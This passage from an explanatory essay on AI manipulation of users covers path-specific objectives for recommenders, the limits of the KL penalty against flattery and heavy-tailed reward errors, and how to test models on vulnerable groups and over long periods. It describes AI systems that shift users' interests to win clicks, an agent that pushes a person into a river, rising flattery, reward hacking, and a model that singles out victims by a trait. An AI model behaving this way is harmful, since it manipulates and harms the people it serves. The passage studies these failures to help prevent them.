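All these corrections require somebody to say which answers are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid having to say which preferences are good. They let the system influence people but remove its reason to do so deliberately. A recommendation can earn clicks by two routes:

recommendation → click

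recommendation → change in the user's interests → later clicks

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the agent for clicks from both routes. If R(a, Z) is the reward for action a when the user's interests are Z, the ordinary agent maximises R(a, Zₐ), where Zₐ stands for the interests that the action produces. The *path-specific* agent maximises R(a, Z₀), where Z₀ stands for the interests the user would have had after some default action, so it earns nothing from the second route, changing the user's interests.

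In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an ordinary system gains 100 points in total by showing Bob three conspiracy theories, because he comes to like them after the first. If the path-specific calculation keeps his interests fixed as they are now, each theory counts as −100 and the total is −300, so the system scores higher by not showing them.

A path-specific agent still responds to changes it didn't plan. In a small test, an agent could reach an ice cream by a short route worth 10 points, which a person was blocking, or by a long route worth 1. An ordinary agent pushed the person into a river and took the short route. The path-specific agent took the long route unless the person was already in the river. Similarly, a path-specific recommender would start showing Bob conspiracy theories if he came to like them for reasons unrelated to its recommendations.

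Farquhar and colleagues also tested a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed this change with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, because even random recommendations altered users' interests somewhat. The method removes the incentive to change people, but it is safe only if unintended changes are harmless.

The main obstacle is calculating Z₀. The method requires knowing what would happen if Bob saw conspiracy theories but his interests developed as if he had not. Nobody can observe such a person, though an experiment can compare people who saw the theories with people who did not. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't generally identify these effects over more than one step. A designer needs a causal model of how recommendations, interests and clicks affect one another, and such models are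 seldom available outside simulations. Somebody also has to measure interests or beliefs and decide which of them the system must not use.

That decision is especially hard for a chatbot, because advice works by changing beliefs. If every belief were off limits, the chatbot would get no credit for the benefits of correcting a misconception, but if only some beliefs were off limits, the designer would have to distinguish informing from manipulating before training began.

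### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty is often the only one of these safeguards already in place. It limits the size of a change in the policy but not its direction. If the reference model flatters 20 per cent of the time, a rise to 36 per cent and a fall to about 7 per cent both have a divergence of 0.069 nats. The penalty is the same for both, so the reward determines whether flattery rises or falls.

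Penalizing a model for moving far from where it started still helps. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that with an ordinary reward model, policies trained with this penalty did much better than those trained without it. The penalty was no longer necessary once the researchers had made the reward model more cautious about unfamiliar answers. In *ODIN* (2024), a stronger penalty stopped answers from becoming excessively long, but it kept the model close to where it had started and lowered its win score.

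Whether the penalty can contain errors in the reward depends partly on how large the rarest errors are. Suppose the reward model overrates one strange reply by 1,000 points, and the reference model gives that reply once in a million times. Raising its probability to 1 per cent adds 10 points to the average reward but moves the policy only 0.08 nats from the reference model, and users gain nothing. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous ones are not rare enough, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. If errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can make the model more useful. The reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed, which makes rare, enormous errors less of a concern. But training can still increase flattery if the reward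 model consistently scores it slightly too high.

An average divergence can also hide a large change for a few people. Suppose a model encourages a harmful wish 1 per cent of the time, and training raises this to 90 per cent for 2 per cent of users and changes nothing for anyone else. The divergence is 3.8 nats for those users but 0.076 nats averaged over all users, which is only slightly more than the divergence from the rise in flattery from 20 to 36 per cent.

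### Testing particular people, and testing for longer

The same arithmetic applies to tests before release. Suppose a model harms three-quarters of the vulnerable users and nobody else. In 200 conversations with randomly chosen users, about three will be harmful, which a developer might dismiss as noise, whereas about 150 will be harmful if all 200 are with vulnerable users.

Developers should therefore test known groups, such as people with addictions, but they may not know which groups to choose. For example, Williams and colleagues' model learned to identify its victims by their favourite colour. A broader test would send the model the same request many times, vary what its memory contains about the user, and check whether the advice changes in ways the user's circumstances don't justify. The conversations also need to be long enough for the model to learn about the user.

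A model that keeps learning after release needs repeated tests. One of Kongsilp's models would have looked like a success after one week and a failure after two.

The welfare of users takes even longer to measure. In Liang and colleagues' human study, the two chatbots had almost identical ratings until people learned what they had bought. A developer could randomly assign users to the old or the new model and ask them weeks later what they did and how it turned out. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is a step toward this, but people whose wishes have changed may report that they are satisfied. Follow-up should therefore include facts that don't depend on users' opinions, such as whether they lost money or returned a purchase.

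The survey should also include people who have stopped using the product. Suppose 80 of 100 users rate their lives 8 out of 10 and stay, while the other 20 are harmed, would rate theirs 2, and leave. A survey of current users would give an average of 8, but the average across all 100 people is 6.8.
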